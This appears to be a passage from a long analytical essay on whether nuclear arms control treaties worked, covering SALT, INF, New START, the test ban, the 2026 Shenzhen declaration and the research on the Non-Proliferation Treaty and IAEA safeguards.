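| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | Signed December 1987, in force June 1988 | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Data exchanges, satellites, and inspections until 2001 | The United States withdrew in August 2019 | None |
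| START I | Signed July 1991, in force December 1994 | 6,000 warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications, missile-test data | Expired in December 2009 | None |
| Comprehensive Test Ban (CTBT) | Open for signature since September 1996, never in force | All nuclear tests | A worldwide network of sensors, with inspections only once in force | Still open; Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 | None |
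| New START | Signed April 2010, in force February 2011 | 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Inspections, data exchanges, notifications | Expired on 5 February 2026 | None |

Read literally, the Partial Test Ban comes close to banning the use of nuclear weapons, because it forbids both tests and "any other nuclear explosion" in the places it covers. But Kennedy assured the Senate in September 1963 that the treaty did not limit his authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the United States and its allies. A 1973 American–Soviet agreement obliged the two governments to consult urgently if they seemed to be heading for a nuclear conflict, but it limited no weapons, had no means of verification and preserved each side's right of self-defence.

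### How a limit on weapons could prevent a war

Much of the theory behind these treaties comes from *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), by the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin. They described arms control as cooperation, through treaties or informal understandings, between enemies who both want to avoid a war that neither intends. They thought it should make war less likely, less destructive and less expensive to prepare for, and did not treat having fewer weapons as a goal in itself. A government with only twenty missiles might fear losing them all in a surprise attack, and so be quicker to fire them in a crisis than a government with two hundred on hidden submarines.

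The incentive to strike first depends on the types of weapons as well as their number. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. A country that fires all its missiles destroys 500 of the enemy's and then faces the other 500 with none of its own. If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can aim two at each of the 1,000 silos using only 200 missiles, and it keeps 800 in reserve. Even though neither country has become more aggressive, each now has reason to fear that the other will fire first, and therefore a reason to fire first itself. A treaty that limits the number of warheads on each missile weakens that reason.

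Missile defences can strengthen the same incentive. A defence that could not stop a full attack might still stop the few missiles that survive a first strike, so a country with one may be more willing to attack. The ABM Treaty was based on this reasoning, which some governments still use. In May 2025 China and Russia complained that an American plan for a global missile shield, the "Golden Dome", ignores the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive arms, according to ECNS's *China, Russia urge nuclear-weapon states to abandon Cold War mentality* (2025).

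Limits also affect what governments decide to build. A planner who doesn't know whether the enemy will have 1,500 or 3,000 warheads in ten years has to prepare for 3,000, and the enemy's planners, seeing those preparations, do the same. In the late 1950s, many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles. Satellite photographs of Soviet bases later showed only a few missiles, but the United States had already begun a large build-up.

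A ceiling reduces this kind of planning only if each side can check that the other keeps to it. The 1972 agreements relied on satellites for these checks and barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them. From 1988, the INF Treaty added on-site inspections. Reliable information is useful even without limits, because a government that can see its enemy's missiles unprepared in their bases has less reason to act on a rumour of attack.

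Some limits also give leaders more time. The INF Treaty eliminated the American Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which could have hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. A missile from the United States takes about thirty, so after the treaty a Soviet leader who received a warning of attack would probably have had longer to find out whether it was false.

All of this is plausible, but the evidence is weaker for the later steps of the argument. Researchers can count missiles and read procurement plans, but they have far less evidence that any leader in a crisis held back because a treaty had made the other side's forces less threatening.

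### How New START worked

New START is the best-documented case. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 800 launchers, including those not in use. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* explains that this third limit was meant to stop either side from keeping a large reserve and quickly expanding its deployed force.

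Twice a year the two governments exchanged figures for their forces, and between exchanges they notified each other of changes, such as a missile leaving its base for repair. Each could carry out up to eighteen inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile, and the hosts exposed its front end, with the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them. If the hosts had declared three warheads and the inspectors counted four, the inspecting government would have known that the other side's figures were wrong. The inspectors saw only a few missiles, but the hosts could not know which ones they would choose.

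Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) report in *United States Nuclear Weapons 2026* that the two countries had completed 328 inspections and exchanged 25,017 notifications by the time Russia suspended the treaty in 2023. That is almost six notifications a day for twelve years. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American negotiators, told Michigan Public (2026) that inspectors had visited missile, bomber and submarine bases.

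The ceiling did not cover every nuclear weapon. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry, and did not count the weapons stored at bomber bases. It also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that Russia has about 1,794 of these.

Still, the treaty seems to have changed what both sides deployed. The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines. Russia is thought to have loaded several types of missile with fewer warheads than they can carry, and the Federation of American Scientists estimates that without the limits it could add about 400 warheads to its land-based missiles and 200 to 300 to its submarines. The United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800 and realistically add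 400 to 500 at sea. Both governments also planned their new missiles, submarines and bombers assuming the ceiling would last.

These gaps between what the missiles carried and what they could carry suggest that New START was deeper than SALT I. But they overstate the treaty's effect, because neither military would necessarily have loaded its missiles fully. A submarine whose missiles all carry the maximum load can make only large attacks, and planners also want smaller options.

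### Forty-one years of growth and forty of decline

The world's nuclear stockpiles grew from a few bombs in 1945 to about 70,000 warheads in 1986, and they have since fallen by more than four-fifths. No one has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, either while stockpiles were growing or during the forty years of decline, so the record gives no clear sign that smaller arsenals made nuclear war less likely.

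That weakens the case that the cuts kept the peace, but it does not show that they were useless. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a nuclear attack was 1 per cent a year while arsenals grew, and that treaties then halved it to 0.5 per cent. If each year is independent, the chance of no nuclear attack in either period is about 54 per cent. If the treaties achieved nothing and the risk stayed at 1 per cent, that chance is about 44 per cent. These figures are so close that eighty-one years without a nuclear attack hardly help to distinguish a treaty system that halved the danger from one that did nothing.

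The treaties did not produce all of the decline, either. The American stockpile peaked at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, five years before SALT I, and the world total kept rising for fourteen years after that agreement. In the autumn of 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced the withdrawal of thousands of shorter-range weapons, without a treaty or inspections. None of the treaties in the table required either side to destroy any warheads. The superpowers eliminated 2,692 missiles under the INF Treaty, but they could remove the warheads first and keep them.

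### Two criticisms and the defenders' reply

Colin Gray, a British-American strategist, thought arms control was close to futile. In *House of Cards* (1992) he argued that countries hostile enough to need arms control cannot agree on it until they are friendly enough not to need it, so treaties record what governments already want. The Baruch Plan failed just as the Cold War was beginning, and START I was signed less than five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. More recent events also fit his argument. When President Vladimir Putin suspended New START, he made resuming it conditional on the United States ending its support for Ukraine, and in 2024 China broke off nuclear stability talks with the United States over arms sales to Taiwan.

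Other cases fit Gray's argument badly. Nixon and Brezhnev signed SALT I less than three weeks after the United States began mining the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. The Senate never approved SALT II, because Soviet troops had entered Afghanistan, but Kommersant notes that both sides observed its limits anyway. New START inspections continued for six years after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, until the pandemic stopped them. Gray's argument explains fairly well when governments sign treaties, but it is weaker on what happens afterwards, since some treaties kept working after relations worsened.

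The political scientist Brendan Rittenhouse Green's more troubling criticism, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), is that the treaties moved the competition into areas they did not limit. In his account, American leaders used SALT to freeze the number of launchers, where the Soviet Union was building faster and Congress did not want to pay to keep up. They left accuracy, multiple warheads and submarine tracking unrestricted because American technology was ahead in all three. The number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled during the 1970s while the number of launchers barely changed. By the arithmetic of the 1,000 silos, putting more warheads on the same number of launchers makes a first strike more attractive, and both superpowers could do so without breaking the agreement.

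Russia similarly developed a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered underwater drone under New START, neither of which the treaty's definitions clearly covered. China was never a party and could expand its arsenal without restriction. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, an American under-secretary of state, who called the treaty's limits irrelevant when one nuclear power was expanding its arsenal at a pace not seen in over half a century and another was developing systems that the treaty did not restrict.

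Defenders accept that competition shifts to weapons a treaty doesn't limit, but reply that later agreements can cover those weapons. START I counted warheads as well as launchers. START II, signed in 1993, would have banned land-based missiles with more than one warhead, as the theory recommends, but it never came into force. Defenders also say that critics compare the treaties with an ideal agreement when the real alternative was often no limits at all. Two days before New START expired, Gottemoeller warned a Senate committee that it would harm the United States to deal with China's build-up "while simultaneously facing a rapid Russian upload campaign", in testimony quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor*.

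Her reply defends limits on arsenals well, but it does less to show that the limits made war less likely. On that question, Green's evidence counts against at least one treaty, SALT I. The treaty probably made the number of launchers more predictable, but because it didn't limit multiple warheads, it probably also allowed the most dangerous part of the competition to speed up. Nobody has found a convincing way to judge the combined effect.

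### Violations and withdrawals

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of miles from any border. The ABM Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide a national missile defence. American satellites detected the radar in 1983. Moscow said for years that it was for tracking objects in space, then admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The rule gave Washington a specific violation that it could keep raising, but settling the dispute still took six years and a new Soviet leader.

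By contrast, the dispute over the INF Treaty ended with the United States withdrawing from it. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of developing and testing a banned ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. Russia denied it and accused the United States of violating the treaty with its launchers in Romania. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so neither country could send inspectors to check. The argument lasted five years, and Russia kept the missile. Kristensen and colleagues report that debris photographed in Ukraine in early 2026 confirmed that Russia had fired it there. Russia has also used the Oreshnik, an intermediate-range missile of the class the treaty banned, against Ukraine.

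Downs and colleagues would predict this outcome for a deep treaty with weak punishment. The INF Treaty eliminated a class of missiles for a generation, but once one side decided it wanted such missiles again, the other could only complain or leave. The treaty's collapse changed which missiles people in Ukraine have to fear, but Russia has fired both types only with conventional warheads, so the collapse has not led to the use of nuclear weapons.

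The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002 was legal, because the treaty allowed either party to leave with six months' notice. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II. Cooperation did not break down more widely at the time, and the two presidents had signed a new treaty on deployed warheads only three weeks earlier. But when Putin presented a series of new nuclear weapons in 2018, he described them as an answer to American missile defences. Chayes and Chayes had forecast that a missile defence built in breach of the treaty would put all cooperation at risk. The withdrawal was lawful, so it does not fully test that forecast, but what followed was much slower and milder than they had predicted.

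### Since New START expired

Russia stopped sharing data under New START when it suspended its participation in February 2023, and the United States stopped sharing its own in response. Isachenkov (2023) reported in *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills* that a senior Russian diplomat then said even notices of missile tests would stop. A day later, the diplomat clarified that Russia would still announce ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

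Russia said it would stay within the numerical limits, and American intelligence mostly supported this. The State Department found no large-scale activity above the limits in 2024, though it thought Russia might have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number for part of the year. It could no longer say for certain that Russia was complying. An excess of a few dozen warheads makes no military difference, but inspections under the treaty might have resolved the doubt.

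In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for another year, without verification. President Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but gave no formal answer before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to do nothing drastic for six months. The State Department then rejected the Russian offer, and within days the United States said it was considering a larger arsenal, according to Semafor's *US weighs expanding its nuclear weapons arsenal* (2026). Russia's position was that it would observe the limits as long as the United States did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*. A source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that by August the two countries were holding no talks on the subject (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом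 хорошего*, 2026).

The best public figures on deployed weapons come from the two studies by Kristensen and colleagues.

| | Last official count under the treaty | Estimate for early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,419 warheads (March 2023) | About 1,670 strategic warheads: 1,370 on missiles and 300 at bomber bases |
| Russia | 1,549 warheads (September 2022) | About 1,796 strategic warheads: 1,596 on missiles and 200 at bomber bases |

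The estimates are higher mainly because they count the weapons at bomber bases. The Russian figure for missiles alone is slightly above 1,550, yet Kristensen and colleagues judge that Russia appears to remain below the limits. The margin is too small for outsiders to be sure. Both estimates date from within a few weeks of the treaty's end, so they cannot show what has happened since the limits ended.

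There are few signs of a rapid build-up since then. TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads* reports that the US Air Force has said it is ready to put several warheads on its land-based missiles and restore nuclear weapons to all its B-52 bombers if the president orders it. Congress has provided $62 million to reopen the converted submarine tubes. In October 2026, however, Howard (2026), a naval officer, wrote in *Fewer Boomers. Fewer Tubes. More Adversaries* that each submarine still had 20 working tubes out of 24.

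The treaty's end provides some of the evidence that has been missing. As when Montana's speed limit ended, a rule has disappeared while other conditions, here the weapons, the governments and the war in Ukraine, have stayed much the same. If both sides add hundreds of warheads over the next few years, the treaty was probably holding the numbers down. If they add none, the limits may have mattered less than budgets and military preference. Nine months is too short to tell, because although bombers can take on weapons within days, loading the submarines takes months and refitting the land-based missiles takes years. Russia has also promised to observe the limits, so the rule has only partly gone, and without inspections any change will be harder to see.

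Even a clear result would apply only to the size of arsenals. Nuclear weapons also went unused in the twenty-six years before SALT I, when the superpowers' arsenals had no limits, so a few more years of non-use without New START would be very weak evidence about whether the treaty had made war less likely.

### Nuclear testing after Trump's order

The CTBT has never fully bound any state, because it can come into force only when 44 named states have ratified it, and nine of them have not. The nine include the United States, whose Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. Yet no state that signed the treaty has announced a nuclear test since signing.

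Much of this is the selection effect. The Soviet Union carried out its last test in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, years before the treaty opened for signature. India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which has tested six times since 2006, never signed. France and China are better evidence that the law mattered. Both finished a series of tests in 1996, during the final stage of negotiations, and then stopped. The approaching treaty seems to have given them a deadline, which is the sort of effect before signature that Chayes and Chayes described. But France and China may also have stopped because they had learned what they needed from those last tests.

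The voluntary halt came into doubt in late October 2025, when Trump ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The order was hard to interpret. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) points out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, is responsible for testing warheads, and that some people took Trump to mean missiles. The admiral he had nominated to command American nuclear forces told the Senate that Trump probably did not mean explosions.

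The administration has since moved closer to the literal meaning. In February 2026 it published intelligence that China had secretly carried out very small nuclear tests. It said China had hidden them by "decoupling", or setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. In August a State Department official, Christopher Yeaw, argued that the suspected tests justified preparing for American ones, according to Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization*. In October, Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the United States had also blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to learn how a muffled test registers on its sensors.

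Russia says it still observes the moratorium that the Soviet Union began in 1990, but would respond if the United States or another signatory tested. The Foreign Ministry repeated this on the CTBT's thirtieth anniversary, in a statement carried by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *Amenaza directa a la moratoria* (2026). Russia's Arctic test site has been ready for "full-scale" tests since 2024, according to its commander. By the autumn of 2026, neither Russia nor the United States had announced a nuclear explosion.

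Countries may be keeping to the testing moratorium as much from fear of what others would do as from any legal duty. The specialists interviewed in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test, and to gain more from testing than the United States because they have more left to learn. A new round of tests could lead to new types of warhead and more worst-case planning, the dangers that Schelling and Halperin wanted arms control to reduce.

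### The declaration at Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen. It was the first three-way meeting of the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers. Their joint declaration reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. It set no limits on weapons and no timetable for the dialogue. Putin told reporters that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

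The sentence about nuclear war goes back to President Ronald Reagan, who used similar words in a 1982 speech and put it into a joint statement with Gorbachev at their Geneva summit in November 1985. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits that statement with helping to create the conditions for the INF Treaty and START I. It may have helped, but the next summit, at Reykjavik in 1986, broke down over American plans for missile defence. The INF Treaty became possible only after Gorbachev stopped insisting that it be settled together with missile defence. The five nuclear-weapon states issued the same sentence in January 2022. Seven weeks later, Russia invaded Ukraine and began warning other countries of nuclear consequences if they intervened.

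The formula deals with nuclear war more directly than any of the eight agreements in the table, but it is a political statement that binds nobody. It is also compatible with very different policies. Hilotin (2026) reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'* that Xi called at the summit for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. His government still refuses talks on reducing its own arsenal because it is much smaller than the other two.

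In October the United States and China were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, according to Atwood and Winkie (2026) in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns*. This more modest proposal might do more of what Schelling and Halperin had in mind, because the visits would let each government check some of its fears about the other even without a limit on weapons. Washington and Moscow can no longer do that through New START.

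## Whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty kept the number of nuclear states small

The agreements between Washington and Moscow limited states that already had nuclear weapons. Governments negotiated the NPT to stop other states from getting them, and here the record of arms control law looks much better. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, up from four in 1963, although dozens have the money and skill to build them. The treaty's contribution depends on how many states would have acquired nuclear weapons without it.

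### The bargain, article by article

In 1961 the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted an Irish resolution calling for a non-proliferation treaty. The superpowers began to cooperate on one after China's bomb test in October 1964 surprised them both. In *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* (2021), an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, Danny Bressler draws on the historian Francis Gavin and credits that shock with bringing them together. Serious negotiations started in Geneva in 1965, and the treaty opened for signature in July 1968.

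| Article | What it provides |
|---|---|
| I | Nuclear-weapon states may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other states to make them |
| II | All other members may not accept nuclear weapons, make them or seek help in making them |
| III | Those members must accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material, and exporters may supply them only under safeguards |
| IV | Members keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, and those that can must help others to develop it |
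| V | Nuclear-weapon states must share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions (a dead letter) |
| VI | Every member must negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament |
| VII | Groups of states may set up nuclear-weapon-free zones |
| VIII | Members may amend the treaty, and may meet every five years to review it |
| IX | A nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 |
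| X | A member may leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests |

The treaty is unequal: five states keep their nuclear weapons for now, and every other member gives up the option of building them in return for civilian technology, a promise of disarmament with no deadline, and some assurance that its neighbours are giving up the option too. Article IX also prevents states that tested later from joining as nuclear powers, so India, which first tested in 1974, could join only by disarming.

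Article IV leaves a large gap, because the plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium for reactors can also make material for bombs. Carl Robichaud, who co-leads nuclear grant-making at the charity Longview Philanthropy, writes in Asterisk that a state can meet all its obligations while coming "a screw's turn" from a weapon. The state could then leave the treaty under Article X.

The treaty was weak in its early years. France and China stayed out until 1992, and several states with weapons programmes stayed out for as long or longer. India's test alarmed the main exporters of nuclear technology, who drew up lists of equipment that they would sell only under safeguards. Membership rose from 46 states to 91 by 1975. In 1995 the members extended the treaty indefinitely, and it now covers about 190 states. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined, and North Korea is the only member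 to have announced its withdrawal.

### How safeguards work

The NPT has no inspectors of its own and relies on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. The agency uses accounting and inspections, known as safeguards, to check that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards focus on material because every nuclear weapon needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which states can make only in large, expensive plants. These safeguards have become the model for proposals for an "IAEA for AI".

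A state without nuclear weapons first declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency and gives it the designs of the plants that handle the material. The plants then keep accounts. Suppose one starts the year with 500 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships out 180 kg, so it should have 520 kg left. If inspectors find only 518 kg, they have to work out whether the missing 2 kg is a measurement error, a residue in the pipes or a diversion. They weigh containers, send samples to a laboratory, and leave seals and cameras so they can tell on the next visit whether anyone has moved anything.

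The IAEA treats 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. That much could hardly go missing from a research reactor unnoticed. But in a plant that separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. So accounting cannot rule out a diversion in the largest plants, and inspectors there depend more heavily on cameras, seals and being on site.

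If a state refuses access or cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's head reports it to a board of 35 governments. The board can find the state in breach and refer it to the Security Council, which can demand cooperation or impose sanctions. The Council has done so against Iraq, Iran and North Korea. The NPT itself sets no penalties, and any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto sanctions in the Council.

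Until the 1990s, inspectors mostly checked what states had declared. Iraq had belonged to the treaty from the start, yet it ran a large secret nuclear weapons programme, partly beside buildings that inspectors visited. Outsiders learned its scale only after the Gulf War of 1991. Bressler reports that investigators found a weapon design and about 36 kg of weapons-grade uranium, and that experts later thought Iraq might have been less than a year from a test. The uranium was research reactor fuel that the IAEA had been counting all along, and Iraq planned to seize it between inspections.

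The agency's board responded by affirming that inspectors must check whether a declaration is complete as well as correct. In 1997 it approved the Additional Protocol, which gives them the means to do this. A state that accepts the protocol also reports its uranium mines, centrifuge parts factories and fuel cycle research. Inspectors can visit more places at short notice and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of enriched uranium. But the protocol is voluntary, and Robichaud counted 140 states that had accepted it. Syria had not, and the IAEA largely missed the reactor Syria was building at Al-Kibar until Israel bombed the site in 2007.

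Bressler thinks that sceptics underrate the treaty's safeguards. Even without penalties, the treaty gives other governments the information they need to impose sanctions or threaten force. A state that expects inspectors to catch it may also never start a weapons programme. Nobody can observe the programmes that states decided against for this reason, so the record understates whatever deterrent effect safeguards have, and nobody can say how large that effect is.

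### Kennedy's forecast as a baseline

On 21 March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that "15 or 20 or 25 nations" might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. People who credit the NPT often compare this figure with the nine nuclear states today. If Kennedy was right about where the world was heading, something has kept between six and sixteen states from getting nuclear weapons.

His warning drew on a secret study that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had given him a month earlier. McNamara thought eight more states might have the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, West Germany and Israel. Together with the four existing nuclear states, that would make twelve. The higher numbers came from a less definite expectation that many others could follow as the cost fell, perhaps to a fifth of its earlier level.

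China, Israel, India and South Africa built nuclear weapons, and none of them belonged to the NPT when it did so. Sweden, Australia, West Germany and Japan all ratified the treaty between 1970 and 1976, and none of them has built a nuclear weapon. This pattern would appear if the treaty worked, but it would also appear if the states that wanted the bomb stayed out and the others signed.

Forecasters of the time mistook the ability to build a bomb for a decision to build one. Denis Healey, later Britain's defence secretary, wrote in 1960 that no country physically able to build a bomb had yet resisted the temptation. American intelligence estimated in 1957 that Sweden would have its first weapon by about 1961. Sweden still had none when the NPT came into force nine years later, so the forecast had already failed without the treaty. McNamara's list also left out Pakistan and North Korea, which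 did build weapons.

Counting new nuclear states before and after the treaty gives a slightly better comparison. Six states acquired nuclear weapons in the twenty-five years before the NPT came into force, or about one every four years. Four have built them in the fifty-six years since, or one every fourteen, not counting Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet weapons. The slowdown is striking because many more states could build a bomb in 1990 than in 1950. But around the time the treaty arrived, alliances also grew stronger, export controls tightened, and states learned more about what a weapons programme costs.

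Interest in nuclear weapons had also begun to fade before the treaty. *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint* (Potter 2010) describes research by Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt, who found that the share of states with nuclear weapons activities declined after 1960. They attribute part of the decline to the Irish resolution and the norm it expressed. *Deproliferation Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis from the University of California, San Diego, finds that nearly three times as many states have stopped such activities as have kept their programmes. Kennedy was describing a danger, so subtracting today's nine nuclear states from his figure does not measure what the treaty achieved.

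### The statistical evidence

Researchers have also compared members of the treaty with non-members. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, 2016) lists 13 such studies. Six found less proliferation among members, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to Bressler's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* (CSIS).

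The tally of studies is less discouraging for the treaty than it seems, because only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons and a study could easily miss a real effect. Programmes are also secret, so their start dates are uncertain, and changing one date can alter a result. The studies also measure different things. Potter cites Philipp Bleek, who found that signing the NPT made no difference to whether states started a programme, but that members were less likely to finish one. Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that members were only slightly less likely to pursue weapons, and concluded that the spread of technology under the treaty cancelled out the benefit.

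The selection effect weakens all of these comparisons. Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar, whose study Potter thought the most carefully designed on this point, found that states in safe surroundings, or without the means to build a bomb, joined relatively quickly, while states that were giving up more tended to wait.

Fuhrmann and Lupu tried to correct for this by matching. They used each country's known characteristics to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty. They then paired country-years (one country in one year) that looked very similar except that one country had joined and the other had not, and compared how often each group pursued or acquired nuclear weapons. If the pairs are alike in everything else that matters, the remaining difference is the effect of the treaty.

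The estimated yearly chance that a state would pursue nuclear weapons was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it. If these rates stayed constant and each year were independent, a state outside the treaty would have about a 50 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons at some point in ten years (1 − 0.9335¹⁰), compared with about 11 per cent for a member.

The ten-year figures show the size of the gap, but they are a poor forecast for any particular country. Around fifty states were outside the treaty in 1975. If each had a 6.65 per cent chance of starting a programme each year, more than three would have started one annually, and far fewer did. The rate is more plausible for the minority of states that had both rivals and the industry to build a bomb. It would also be misleading if it counted every year in which a programme was running, because one ten-year programme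 would then count as ten events.

Bressler's more fundamental objection is that the treaty's effect may be impossible to identify from these data, however good the statistics. One government might never have wanted the bomb and might sign to get reactor technology. Another might want the bomb but sign under pressure, then find that inspectors make a secret programme too risky. In a third country, one leader might sign and a successor might regret it but not dare to expel the inspectors. The treaty would have restrained only the second and third governments, yet all three would appear in the data as members without nuclear weapons. Asking them would not help, since all would have reason to claim that they never wanted the bomb.

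Governments choose whether to join the treaty, so researchers cannot assign membership at random as they would in an experiment. Matching is a substitute, but it accounts only for the differences researchers can measure. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this and ran a sensitivity test to measure how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn their result. Bressler reports that it would have to be quite strong and calls their study the most credible statistical answer so far.

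Small omissions, such as a badly measured military dispute, are therefore probably not a serious concern. A government's private wish for the bomb is a greater concern, because it could well have a large influence on both whether the government joined the treaty and whether it sought weapons. The bias could also run the other way. Some governments that wanted weapons joined the treaty for cover or to get technology, which makes the treaty look less effective than it was.

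Jeffrey Kaplow, a political scientist who had worked on proliferation for the American government, extends the argument in *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), concluding that the NPT has slowed proliferation. His explanation starts from reciprocity. In an earlier working paper, *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, he assumes that each member would rather cheat if it believed compliance by others had fallen below its own minimum. Suppose a government will stay non-nuclear as long as it believes that at least 90 per cent of members are complying. If the discovery of several secret programmes lowers its estimate from 95 to 85 per cent, it will start one too.

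On this theory, good and bad records of compliance both sustain themselves. Kaplow's tests on violations of the non-proliferation rules support it, and his chapter *Compliance* (Kaplow, 2022) finds the same reasoning in Japan's debates about whether to build nuclear weapons. If he is right, states outside the treaty also have less reason to arm when their neighbours have joined. Comparing members with non-members may therefore understate the treaty's effect, because the control group gets some of the benefit.

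Kaplow's other findings are less favorable to the treaty. The chapter *Enforcement* (2022) shows that violators are less likely to face severe punishment the more of the system's agreements they have joined. Kaplow also finds that membership increases a state's latent capability, its ability to acquire a weapon quickly if it decides to. *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) questions whether the causes of proliferation were the same in 2010 as in 1945, as most of this research assumes.

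The statistics make it more likely than not that the treaty reduced proliferation, but they do not provide a reliable estimate of how many nuclear arsenals it prevented.

### Alliances, pressure and lack of interest

American security guarantees, rather than the treaty, may explain why some states did not build nuclear weapons. The United States promised to defend its allies in Europe and Asia, and Robichaud describes this as a transaction in which allies gave up the bomb in return for protection. This seems to fit West Germany and Japan. But Etel Solingen, a political scientist whose work Potter discusses, found little connection between Japan's trust in the American guarantee and its interest in nuclear weapons. Nor did the superpowers' commitments to Israel, Pakistan, Iraq and North Korea persuade those states to forgo nuclear weapons. Potter does not think her evidence is conclusive,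 though he notes that the few relevant statistical studies are consistent with it.

The superpowers also used pressure. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman model the treaty as collusion, in which Washington and Moscow each held back its own allies because the other was doing the same. Bell et al. (2023) list the tools the United States used, including penalties for states with weapons programmes and control over civilian nuclear supplies. They attribute much of the success to American military and economic power. According to *The Hegemon's Tool Kit*, an Arms Control Today review of a book by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, the system weakens when Washington gives it less attention.

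Bressler finds the collusion model convincing for the Cold War but points out that the treaty outlasted the Cold War. France, China, Argentina and Brazil all joined afterwards, when there were no longer two superpowers to collude. It is also hard to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of pressure, because the pressure was often meant to make states join. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while it had a secret weapons programme, because the United States and Canada were threatening to withhold civilian nuclear technology. If a researcher credits that decision to American power, the treaty will seem to have had little separate effect, even though Washington was using it to define what it wanted.

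Perhaps most governments did not want the bomb. Jacques Hymans, another political scientist Potter cites, attributes the treaty's apparent success mainly to the fact "that few state leaders have desired the things it prohibits". He adds that if the treaty had been decisive, there should have been far more proliferation before most states joined it. This is a good argument, but it is weaker because few states could have built a bomb in those years. Solingen explains the lack of interest partly by economics. Governments that depend on foreign trade and investment have more to lose from a weapons programme than those with closed economies.

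South Africa built six nuclear weapons outside the treaty and dismantled them before joining in 1991. Since it had already built them, neither cost nor lack of ability explains why it gave them up. Ford argued that the reasons lay mainly in domestic politics. The treaty helped afterwards, when IAEA inspectors compared the country's production records with its remaining material, so its neighbours did not have to rely only on its word that no bombs were left.

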